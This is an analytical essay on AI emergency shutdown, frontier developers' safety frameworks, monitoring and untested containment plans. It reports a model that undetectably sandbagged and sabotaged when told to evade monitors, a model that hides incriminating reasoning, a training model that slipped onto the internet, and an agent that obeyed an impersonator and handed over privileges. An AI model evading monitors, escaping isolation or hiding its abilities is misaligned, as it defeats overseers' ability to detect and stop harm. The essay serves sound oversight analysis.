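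A measure can be rated highly even if nobody has put it into practice. Governments know how to inspect a building, but they would have to agree on which buildings to inspect, who may enter and what happens if the owner refuses. Chip licences need a similar agreement, because a country that left the lock out of its chips would have a supply that nobody else could switch off. Barnett and colleagues argue that these arrangements have to exist before anyone needs them, and that tracking chips becomes harder the longer governments wait.

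### The costs of an abrupt stop

Opponents worry that shutting down a model would also disrupt work that depends on it. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that business processes built on a model "could be disrupted overnight" if it suddenly became unavailable. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security thinks smaller companies would suffer most, because they are more likely to depend on the same few models. Papernot calls the potential costs "enormous" in the NDTV article and expects them to rise as institutions automate more of their work.

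Companies can reduce these costs by preparing. ITPro's interviewees recommend that each business list the processes that depend on AI, keep a fallback for the important ones and avoid relying on a single provider. A harness that can switch to a second provider protects the business during an outage, but it also lets Nguyen's rogue agent survive a shutdown. Businesses would need a way to tell the harness whether its model has failed or somebody has stopped it deliberately.

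The other drawback is that attackers might seize the switch. Perez cites Triton, malware that investigators found in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. Its makers designed it to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state in an emergency. Investigators discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

A simpler attack may also work. Perez cites a study of AI agents in which a stranger changed his display name to that of an agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. The agent obeyed, deleted its files and gave him its administrative privileges. If more people can stop a system, an attacker has more people to impersonate, so Perez wants software outside the agent to check who is giving the order and whether they have the right to give it. Concentrating the power is also dangerous, because anyone who stole the signing key of a worldwide chip authority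 could threaten to stop every licensed chip.

Keeping a switch obscure to prevent misuse can be a mistake. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising the stop buttons on its escalators for fear of pranksters. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

### The stop that developers already have

A developer can still turn off the servers it controls. Vermeer told Hall that such local measures could be enough for the kinds of incident seen so far. NDTV reports that Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, considers an emergency shutdown "theoretically and practically possible" for a centralised system that its operator fully controls. He thinks shutdown becomes much harder once AI programs have permission to act on other people's software and machines.

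This reply defeats the claim that a switch is impossible, at least for most of what frontier developers run today. Their largest models need expensive clusters of chips, and as long as the developer holds the only copy of the weights, switching off its clusters stops the model everywhere. It does not cover weights that have already leaked or processes that agents have started elsewhere. It also shows only that a developer could stop its servers, not that it has practised doing so.

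It is sometimes possible to stop software even after it has spread to many computers. The Conficker worm began spreading in November 2008, and antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that manage web addresses worked together to contain it. A participant later said, in a review that Perez quotes, that the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". The precedent is encouraging for simple programs, but it is only weak evidence that a similar effort could stop a system that can change its plans.

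### Opposite conclusions from the same premise

If no switch will ever stop a capable AI system everywhere, Barnett and colleagues see that as a reason to intervene before a company trains such a system. They warn that regulating dangerous AI after its release would need much more invasive measures and "may not be possible at all". Coxon's proposal for a temporary ban on improving AI models fits this reasoning.

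Others respond by abandoning the idea of a switch. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that the British government has rejected calls for one. Its title comes from the objection that a country with its own switch would still be at the mercy of superintelligences built in the United States. NDTV reports that Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at Sorbonne University, fears that talk of a switch encourages the misleading idea that the greatest risk is AI developing a will of its own. He is more worried about people's growing dependence on the technology.

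Anyone who shares Ganascia's view loses little by dropping the demand for a global switch. The argument about American superintelligences concerns protection from other countries' systems, so it is weaker than it looks. A British company would still benefit from being able to stop an agent that was damaging the company's network.

To halt dangerous training worldwide, governments would need to know where the chips are, inspect the data centres and shut down those that broke the rules. A global off switch would need much of the same machinery, so opponents of development who think governments will never build that machinery also have to doubt that governments could enforce a ban.

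## The case that present safety practice is adequate

Defenders of present practice, who seldom claim to have one switch that stops everything, argue that several partial safeguards together provide the protection critics want from such a switch, and provide most of it before an emergency starts. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) calls this "defense in depth", meaning that if one layer fails, another should prevent the harm, limit it, or alert staff in time to intervene.

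When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a voluntary global slowdown in 2026, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, and President Trump both disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Their disagreement doesn't by itself show that they think present safety practice is adequate, because someone who thinks the safeguards are poor might still oppose a slowdown for fear that a rival country would pull ahead.

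The best outside support for the defenders of present practice comes from METR, an independent organisation that studies the risks of AI systems. It spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low. The review covers one company at one date, and only the dangers of AI that speeds up AI research, but the reviewers had access to unpublished data and saw much more than the public can.

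### How a safety framework works

A safety framework ties a company's precautions to what its models can do. The company names a capability that would make severe harm much more likely (a capability threshold), tests each new model for it, decides which safeguards a model with that capability needs, and decides whether to go ahead. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve published frameworks. Nine contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development.

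OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds. A model with a "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with a "Critical" capability also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards to require. According to Axios, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates back to 2023.

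In version 3.0 of its framework, which METR included in the comparison, Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then works out the smallest set of capabilities the model would need to cause it. It calls these "critical capability levels". They cover misuse, AI that speeds up machine-learning research, and misalignment.

Anthropic has moved away from fixed lists of controls. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned systems with access to sensitive assets, and for automated research. At each threshold, it recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely. Anthropic's own staff draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the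 argument is good enough. If it depends heavily on the claim that other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve it.

Whether a company has crossed the research threshold can depend heavily on how the threshold is defined. One way to cross it is for AI to help double the rate of progress, which Anthropic defines as making two years' progress in one. If computing power and better methods together normally make training nine times more effective each year, two years' progress would make it 81 times more effective (9 × 9). A company that only doubled its researchers' output might fall far short of that, because twice the effort does not necessarily bring twice the progress.

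### GPT-6 Astra, from threshold to release

GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the company's Critical threshold for hacking. A model meets that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target from a general instruction. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra met the threshold. It tightened its controls before it was certain, which is how a precautionary system should work.

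OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in the tests that followed, Astra scored 100 percent on a public set of tasks that required it to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second set from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. On this set, Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two unreported flaws. In tests led by human experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer.

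OpenAI then had to guard against criminals using Astra and against Astra taking unauthorised actions of its own. To stop criminals, it trained the model to refuse their requests. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a test that used known tricks for getting round safeguards, compared with 59 percent for Sol.

A 91.5 percent block rate is not reassuring on its own, because an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59 percent chance of getting through at least once if each attempt were independent (1 − 0.915¹⁰). But ten suspicious requests also make an account easier to notice, and OpenAI monitors for abuse across conversations and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. The defenders' argument is strongest here, because repeated attempts to get past one safeguard expose the attacker to another.

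To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the hacking evaluation involved in the Hugging Face breach and added tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. Sol, without the public product's safeguards, went after these targets in 56 percent of tests, and Astra did so in none. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk enough to release Astra, and it launched the model two days later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced hacking features at first.

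The same launch exposed a weakness in the layers. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra controls this text better than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When OpenAI's testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. A model that can hide its ability undermines both testing, the framework's second step, and the monitoring meant to catch what testing misses.

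OpenAI replies that Astra behaved this way mainly when instructed to, and that it otherwise respects restrictions better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. Fewer flags could mean that the monitors missed more. The test with the tempting targets supports the view that Astra misbehaved less, since it measured what the model tried to do, but OpenAI designed and ran that test itself.

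### What a developer can do while it holds the weights

Deployment control gives the developer several chances to stop a harmful request. Anthropic's 2024 plans, still posted on its policy page, describe four layers (Anthropic, 2026). The company first decides who gets access and on what terms. Classifiers, smaller AI models trained to recognise dangerous material, then screen requests and replies in real time. Slower, more thorough monitoring looks for anything the classifiers missed. Finally, staff adjust the safeguards to counter newly discovered tricks. Anthropic's current policy commits it to keeping protections of this kind at least as strong as they are now.

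Anthropic also tests these protections. To test its bioweapons classifiers, it used to rely heavily on a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding ways past them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company aimed to build an internal method that would find at least as much as all the bounty hunters combined. In October it declared that goal met, after comparing its automated system with bounties that ran from April to September. The test had a clear standard, though Anthropic judged the result itself.

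OpenAI has added a way to stop individual tasks. A monitor pauses Astra's work when it detects signs of unauthorised activity. In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may then have to review the action before the model continues. For software that connects to the model directly, the task ends.

Such small stops have an advantage over an emergency switch because a company will hesitate to shut down a whole service, but can stop one suspicious task with little disruption. The monitors therefore get daily use, which exposes their mistakes. OpenAI warned that they would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. These errors annoy customers and create pressure to loosen the settings, but they also give the company evidence about where to set them.

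The small stops don't replace the large one, though, because they work only if a monitor notices something. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the case about misaligned models into eight claims. One is that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour, unknown to the company, is "very unlikely". Another is that, if such misalignment did exist, the other protections would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The second claim is much weaker, so Anthropic is relying mainly on its models not being misaligned in this way, and a critic who doubts that will find little reassurance in the second claim.

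### Releasing a model in steps

The argument for gradual release is that limited use reveals faults while the developer can still correct them. Suppose a model does something harmful once in every 10,000 tasks. A trial of 10,000 tasks would have about a 63 percent chance of revealing the fault and would cause one incident on average. If the developer instead released the model to the public and it handled ten million tasks a day, the fault would appear about a thousand times on the first day.

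By the same calculation, a fault that appears once in a million tasks has only a one percent chance of turning up in that trial, but would cause about ten incidents a day after full release. Rare faults therefore usually emerge only when many people are already using the model. Gradual release cannot replace a working means of withdrawal, because the developer needs one to restrict access quickly when such a fault appears.

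A trial group also has to resemble the eventual users. OpenAI first tested Astra's advanced hacking features with people it had chosen for security work, and planned to widen access later through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders. Such testers are well placed to find technical faults, but few will behave like criminals. Developers fill part of this gap with red teams, which are people or AI systems assigned to attack the safeguards. A model that recognised a trial and behaved well until it ended would be harder to deal with, because a longer trial might reveal nothing more.

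Developers can also release a model widely with strict limits and relax them later. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to restrict users more than it ultimately wanted, and said it would adjust them with experience. This is sensible because a filter that blocks too much usually does less damage than one that blocks too little, although it may hinder security staff who are trying to repair a flaw.

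Developers do sometimes hold back a model when the evidence is bad or incomplete. OpenAI says it has done so with GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to Astra. Thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that Amodei lists the delay of the Mythos model and unusually strict biology filters among Anthropic's costly safety choices. These decisions count against the claim that staged release is only a slower route to a launch the company has already decided on. They cost the companies money, and each company could have chosen otherwise.

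### Frameworks that companies can rewrite

Critics object that the frameworks are too vague to bind anyone. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, says OpenAI does not state how confident it must be that a safeguard works, so the document isn't "much of a commitment". Two companies could both promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk while one accepted ten times as much danger as the other. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it had strengthened the requirements behind that phrase. It has since introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

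The 2025 version also loosened OpenAI's earlier commitment not to release any model that presented more than a medium risk. OpenAI would now consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable precautions, and even a critical-risk one if a competitor had already released something similar, as Fortune (2025) reported. The defence of this last exception is that a second dangerous model adds less danger than the first. That may be true, but the exception leaves the public with the least protection when competitors are already releasing the most dangerous models.

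GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes a larger change in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic also turned some of its most demanding standards, including one for protecting model weights from theft, into recommendations for the whole industry. It made these changes because it feared that if careful companies paused alone, the least careful would set the pace of development. GovAI stresses that Anthropic did not lower any of the safeguards already in place.

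Anthropic still promises to delay, but only in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model (one that crosses its threshold for automated research) and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

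Neither condition looks easy to meet. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that, according to Amodei, the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic will therefore rarely have clear evidence of a safe lead. The other promise lapses if a single competitor with a highly capable model is careless. Anthropic can still pause whenever it likes, and says it would "strongly consider" doing so in other cases.

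It used that freedom in November, when it put off pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Mathur reports that the company had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The delay is good evidence that a company may stop without a pledge that forces it to, but weaker evidence about what the company would do if a competitor were about to overtake it.

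Companies also decide when they have crossed their own thresholds. Anthropic revised the definition of its research threshold in April and again in July, and admitted that the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July wording, AI could make research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be and still not cross the threshold, as long as overall progress was steady or slowing. METR estimated from benchmark scores that Anthropic's models had been improving since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, which puts a threshold of two near the middle of the range.

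METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the research threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors the next day that it had determined the threshold was met. Anthropic based this determination on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Both statements can be true, but an outsider would struggle to say which day the stricter rules should have begun.

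The frameworks are no longer purely voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, so a company that ignores its own can break the law. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices fit that law and the European Union's code of practice. However, a company still writes most of its framework and may write a separate one for the regulators. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, as relayed by thezvi, says Anthropic's legal compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment.

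Anthropic accepts part of the criticism. It acknowledges in its policy that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good risk assessment, and says that third parties should ideally judge whether a developer's argument is adequate. That position is hard to reconcile with a claim that the company's own judgement is enough.

### Models that only employees use

The Hugging Face breach shows that deployment controls can work well but have limits. The research agents lacked the safeguards that OpenAI's public products had at the time, and OpenAI concluded from later tests that those safeguards would have prevented the breach. OpenAI did not learn of the attack until a week after it happened and has since deactivated the unreleased model that played a key role, according to Fortune (2026).

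OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains part of the delay. The company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run and experiment in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring for all tool-using training and evaluation with models at least as capable as Sol. Detectors inside the model check each piece of text it generates and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

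The company also aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a possible problem. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent could therefore keep working for about an hour after the first sign of trouble, which is far less than a week. Once someone gives the order, a system called the Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Most of the hour is spent on raising the alert and deciding whether to pause, and a faster switch would not shorten those steps.

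OpenAI also required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before employees could work with it, and the company now trains frontier models without live access to the internet. It has its strongest models try to break out of these isolated environments to find weaknesses before another model does. The isolation has still failed at least once. IT之家 reports that on 20 September a model in training used a faulty network setting to get limited internet access, and that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

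Anthropic reviews models before deploying them internally. Its policy requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days of judging that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any model it has already analysed. Employees may be using the model during those 30 days, so the public could learn of a serious new risk weeks after it began.

The gap matters more as companies keep their best models to themselves for longer. METR found that unreleased models were driving the acceleration of Anthropic's research. On average, employees with access to the most capable one estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That figure comes from informal polls and may be too high, but it explains why a company would use such a model before it was ready for customers. Gradual release then begins only after the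 model has had months of access to the company's code, computers and plans for its successor.

The companies' leaders now propose extending the idea of gradual release to development. Amodei wants a law requiring risk assessments before training and internal deployment, with regulators able to block either. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggest a series of capability limits, and a company could pass each one only after showing that its safeguards were adequate, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The main requirement at the first limit would be that people can still monitor what the model is doing.

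OpenAI would set those limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that scores would be hard to compare between laboratories and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's published scores, because they come from its internal code. The proposal is promising in principle, but nobody could enforce it yet. Both plans also concede that present practice does not cover the stage when the most capable models are first put to use.

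### Weights that anyone can download

Nearly everything described so far depends on the developer running the model. With open weights, the only safeguard the developer fully controls is the decision whether to publish. A framework can govern that decision. Meta, for example, committed in its framework to stop developing any model that reached the critical risk threshold if the company could not reduce the risk. But if the tests miss a danger, the developer cannot recall the weights after publishing them.

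Defenders of open release reply that a developer can first run a model on its own servers and publish the weights only after months of ordinary use have exposed the common faults. They can also argue that publishing a model does little harm if equally capable ones are already freely available. These arguments are reasonable for models well behind the frontier, but they do little to address rare faults or the risk from the first open model to have a dangerous ability.

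Open weights also limit what a careful company can achieve by restricting its own model. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones, and some Chinese developers, including Moonshot AI, publish their weights. If one of them matched Astra's hacking ability on that schedule and published the weights, OpenAI's restrictions would have given defenders less than about a year to repair their systems. That time is useful, particularly if Astra helps to find the flaws, but afterwards anyone with enough computing power could run a comparable model without OpenAI's filters or monitors.

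## Whether developers have tested means of stopping their systems

Critics and defenders of the frontier developers disagree about whether the companies have practised stopping their own systems, which an inspector could in principle check. Several outside groups have graded companies on related questions. The most relevant assessment came from Guidelight AI Standards in August 2026. Guidelight promotes safe practices in frontier AI development, and its chief scientist, Steven Adler, is a former safety researcher at OpenAI.

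Guidelight compared Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI on six practices from its own standard, called Control. According to Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026), it used only public material. The practices include logging and monitoring what AI systems do inside the company, suspending work when flagged behaviour increases, and having independent parties check the controls. Guidelight also looked for containment plans. According to Inc. Russia, Guidelight expects such a plan to state who may keep working with a model that has tried to escape control, and on what conditions.

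OpenAI scored highest, with 3 out of 5, and Anthropic and Meta scored lowest. Guidelight concluded that the public evidence suggested few containment protocols were ready for an emergency.

OpenAI's score came largely from its responses to past security incidents. It had several times suspended work after them, including internal development and training, and had described what had to happen before the work could restart. Adler linked the better score to the Hugging Face breach, after which OpenAI disclosed more about how it isolates misbehaving models. Guidelight still could not find a formal public plan for the next such incident. A company could not have earned credit this way if it had never had a serious incident, or if it had stopped its models without telling anyone. Companies that have had no incident could show the same ability by publishing the results of a drill.

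Anthropic's low score is surprising for a company that talks so much about safety. According to Inc. Russia, Guidelight noted in connection with the score that Anthropic's August Risk Report does not mention restricting a model's deployment. The report argues that severe misalignment is unlikely, but even if that is right, the argument is no guide for staff if it happens.

OpenAI said it had used its process for restricting permissions, pausing work, limiting deployment or taking a model fully offline. Google said the assessment did not reflect all its safety measures, but did not answer when asked whether it had an unpublished containment plan. Meta would not say whether it had one and pointed to its system for assessing risk. OpenAI's reply is the most useful because it refers to past events that outsiders can partly check.

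### Grades for control plans

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) covers a wider range of subjects and gives companies letter grades. The institute is a non-profit that organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, so it is not a neutral observer. Anthropic led five of the six domains, and OpenAI led the other, risk assessment. The highest overall grade was Anthropic's C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute also found that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models grew more powerful.

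The December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* graded eight companies on "existential safety", separately from the many other subjects that count towards their overall grades. This category includes whether a company has a credible plan for controlling AI much more capable than today's. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a D, and the other five companies received an F. Anthropic also received an A- for sharing information, so even a fairly open company had little to show on existential safety.

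Euronews (2025) reported that, according to independent analysts, no company had a testable plan for keeping human control over highly capable AI. "Testable" is an easier standard than "tested", because a plan can meet it before anyone has tried it. The plan only has to include a commitment specific enough to fail a test, such as that staff will cut off a misbehaving agent within ten minutes.

These grades do not measure whether a company can shut down its current systems. A company could deserve a D for its plans to control a superintelligence and still be able to stop this year's models quickly. The institute's separate sheets on monitoring and control are more specific. The July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025) reported no control plan and no safeguards in place at Anthropic or DeepSeek. Anthropic had promised in its policy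 at the time to produce a plan once AI could fully automate the work of junior AI researchers. Google DeepMind had an early sketch without technical details.

By November, the Future of Life Institute had still found no public control plan for at least three companies. Another company told the institute in a survey that it had emergency measures and several mechanisms for containing incidents quickly. The reviewers credited the company with demonstrating "internal monitoring readiness", although it had disclosed no formal plan.

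Unlike Guidelight's method, asking companies directly can reveal measures that never appear in public documents, but the assessor has to take the company's word for them. A survey reply about rapid containment is stronger evidence than no statement, but much weaker than a log of what happened when staff used the mechanism.

The 2025 sheets are also out of date, because they came before Anthropic's current policy and OpenAI's new monitoring, so Guidelight's assessment is a better guide to the companies' public plans in 2026. It too predates OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest changes, however.

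### Marking promises against other industries

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) assesses what 12 companies have committed to do, scoring each company on 65 weighted criteria. Each score comes with reasons and quotations from the company's documents, so readers who disagree can see exactly where. The criteria adapt established practice in nuclear power, aviation and finance, on the grounds that the public may expect the same level of assurance from AI companies.

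A framework can score well on such criteria by containing the right commitments, even if staff have never practised carrying them out. Low scores are more informative, because if a company has not even written down who responds to an incident, outsiders have little reason to assume that it has rehearsed the response.

Developers could object that the assessors marked them against standards nobody has agreed for AI. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, partly supports them. The institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, that rapid progress had outpaced several of the practices for overseeing frontier systems, and that risks were now emerging during development itself. It wants to work with developers to establish best practice, which could later become formal standards.

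The objection is reasonable for difficult technical questions, such as how to show that a model is not hiding its intentions. It is much weaker for containment plans, because a company does not need new science to decide who may take a model offline in the middle of the night or to test whether that person can be reached.

### Undisclosed or absent

Assodigitale points out that Guidelight's assessment does not show whether a company without a public plan has a private one. The public cannot tell from a low score whether the company has no plan, has one it has never tested, or holds regular drills in secret.

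A developer's silence is still some evidence that it has no tested plan, and that evidence is stronger if developers with tested plans usually publish them. Suppose half of all developers have a tested plan. If 40 percent of those publish it, then for every 100 developers, 20 publish, 30 have a plan but stay silent, and 50 have no tested plan. A silent developer would then have a 37.5 percent chance of having a plan (30 out of 80), not far below the original 50 percent. If 90 percent of developers with a plan published it, the chance would fall to about 9 percent (5 out of 55).

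The answer may therefore differ between companies. Anthropic publishes long accounts of its risks and safeguards, including unflattering test results, so the lack of a published containment plan is stronger evidence that it has none than it would be for a company that publishes little. This evidence is still not conclusive, because Anthropic might have particular reasons for keeping such a plan private.

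Google's and Meta's replies are also hard to explain by secrecy alone, since a company can confirm that it has a plan without revealing the contents. Neither company did so when given the chance. Their press offices may just have been cautious, but the replies give outsiders no reason to think it more likely that the companies have plans.

Some evidence from people close to the companies suggests there are gaps. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, research fellows who have written with leading researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, told Fortune that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). A company may have a good control, and even have tested it, but leave it switched off for its own researchers. An assessor who reads only the company's policies could miss this.

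In November, Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* relayed an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that researchers were still looking for ways to contain and control unreleased models. Several employees at OpenAI and Anthropic worried that executives would put profit before safety when releasing these models. These accounts are anonymous and secondhand, and worried people may be more willing than others to talk to a journalist. Still, the accounts make it harder to believe that the companies have complete, well-rehearsed containment plans that they haven't disclosed.

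### Why a company might keep its plan secret

The most obvious reason for a company not to publish its full containment plan is security. An intruder who read it would know which accounts the company cancels first, which systems it watches most closely and how long its staff expect containment to take. Companies may also not want to tell competitors how they run their internal systems.

Lily Li, a lawyer who founded the firm Metaverse Law, suggested that companies have a legal as well as a competitive reason for making the vague promises that outside assessors complain about. According to Inc. Russia, she said that customers or others may sue a company for deceptive advertising if it breaks a very specific public promise. A promise to take a dangerous model offline within an hour would give a plaintiff a clearer standard than a promise of an "appropriate" response.

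A similar argument arose over the White House's decision not to publish its framework for testing the cyber capabilities of frontier models. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports critics' objection that nobody approves medicines by secret methods or runs secret safety tests on cars. The column itself argued that there was not yet much to hide, because the science is still immature, and that some knowledge of offensive and defensive hacking is worth keeping private anyway.

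Some details of containment plans deserve protection, but secrecy also protects a company that has no details to hide. A plan that outsiders cannot see may work well in an emergency, but it cannot reassure them beforehand, because a company with an untested plan, or none, could claim to be prepared just as confidently. This matters most to people who bear the risk without being customers, since they cannot ask for a private briefing or take their business elsewhere.

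A developer could publish which position has the authority to stop a model, when the last drill took place and how long it took, while withholding account names and alarm settings. An outside auditor could examine the rest in confidence. METR has already reviewed unpublished Anthropic data on another subject, so this arrangement is practical.

Publishing results would also partly avoid Li's problem. "We stopped the model in 40 minutes on 3 March" has to be true, but it describes the past, so the company cannot break it later. Lawyers might still dislike publication because, if the drill went badly and the company changed nothing, the published result would show that its managers knew about the weakness.

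SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap* argues that containment planning deserves attention because outsiders can measure it, whereas nobody can disprove a prediction of near-term human extinction. But outsiders can measure this planning only if companies publish information about it. At present they can mostly measure disclosure, so a company could improve its score by publishing a good document even if its staff have never read it.

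### What a test would record

Hospital and public laboratories already distinguish between planning for an emergency and practicing for one. *Handling a specimen suspected of containing a high consequence pathogen*, a checklist for clinical laboratories from the US-based Association of Public Health Laboratories, asks whether a communication plan is in place and, separately, whether the laboratory has held drills for events such as a containment breach. An inspector would still need a record to find out how the drills went, since a "yes" to the second question shows only that they were held.

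For an AI developer, the record should start at the first sign of trouble and end when nothing connected with the model is still running. Suppose a company holds a surprise drill on an internal model running several hundred agents, and an outside observer keeps the log.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 02:00 | The observer plants a false sign that an agent is copying the model's weights |
| 02:06 | A monitor alerts the engineer on duty |
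| 02:25 | The engineer reaches a manager who has the authority to stop the model |
| 02:30 | The manager gives the order |
| 02:31 | The model's output stops |
| 02:50 | Staff cancel the last of the agents' credentials |
| 03:10 | The observer finds a scheduled job still running on a rented server, and staff end it |

The company could truthfully say it stopped its model within one minute of the order, but the whole response took 70 minutes, including 24 between the alert and the order. A faster off switch would have saved at most a minute, while giving the engineer on duty the authority to stop the model would have saved much more. A complete list of the agents' scheduled jobs would also have let staff end the last one earlier. A written plan might not have revealed that the engineer lacked this authority or that the list was incomplete.

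OpenAI's figure of 35 seconds for its Control Room corresponds only to the 02:31 line of this log. The figure is useful, and other companies should publish theirs, along with the rest of the log.

According to Scribner, OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before its models breached Hugging Face. Testing new monitoring against a past breach is sensible, but OpenAI built this system after learning how the breach happened, so success is weaker evidence that the system would catch a kind of accident nobody has seen before. Developers also need to detect a problem before they can stop it, and in one of Anthropic's own tests, its monitoring caught only about half of the malicious behaviour.

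Scribner describes the emergency brakes that AI companies are building but mentions no rehearsal of a full shutdown. OpenAI's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". In the log above, removing the manager would have eliminated most of the delay before the order. It would also have removed the person who might notice that the alarm was false, so an automatic system needs drills that test both whether it stops the model and whether false alarms trigger it.

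The conditions of a shutdown drill matter as much as the time recorded. If everyone knows when the drill will take place, the right manager will be at her desk and the result will be better than it would be in a real emergency. The result will also be too good if the company stops one idle copy of a model and reports the result as though it applied to a busy service in several data centres. The record should therefore state who knew in advance, which model was running, how much work it was doing and which systems the drill left out.

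Somebody outside the team being tested should keep the log, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend. The imaginary drill shows one practical reason. The company's staff believed they had finished at 02:50 because they had cancelled every credential on their list, but the remaining job was not on it.

One successful drill would prove fairly little. A stopping procedure that fails 14 percent of the time would still pass 20 independent drills in a row about 5 percent of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). A company would need a long record of drills to show that its procedure was very reliable, and it would have to rebuild part of that record whenever it changed its models, its cloud suppliers or the permissions it gave to agents. Early drills are more useful for finding faults than for showing a high success rate.

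Real stops can also count as tests if somebody records them properly. They happen under real conditions, but the company cannot choose those conditions, and staff dealing with an emergency may have little time to note when each process ended. The log may also begin too late. If a company takes a week to discover an intrusion and then stops its agents in five minutes, a log that begins at the discovery shows only how quickly the company acted once it knew.

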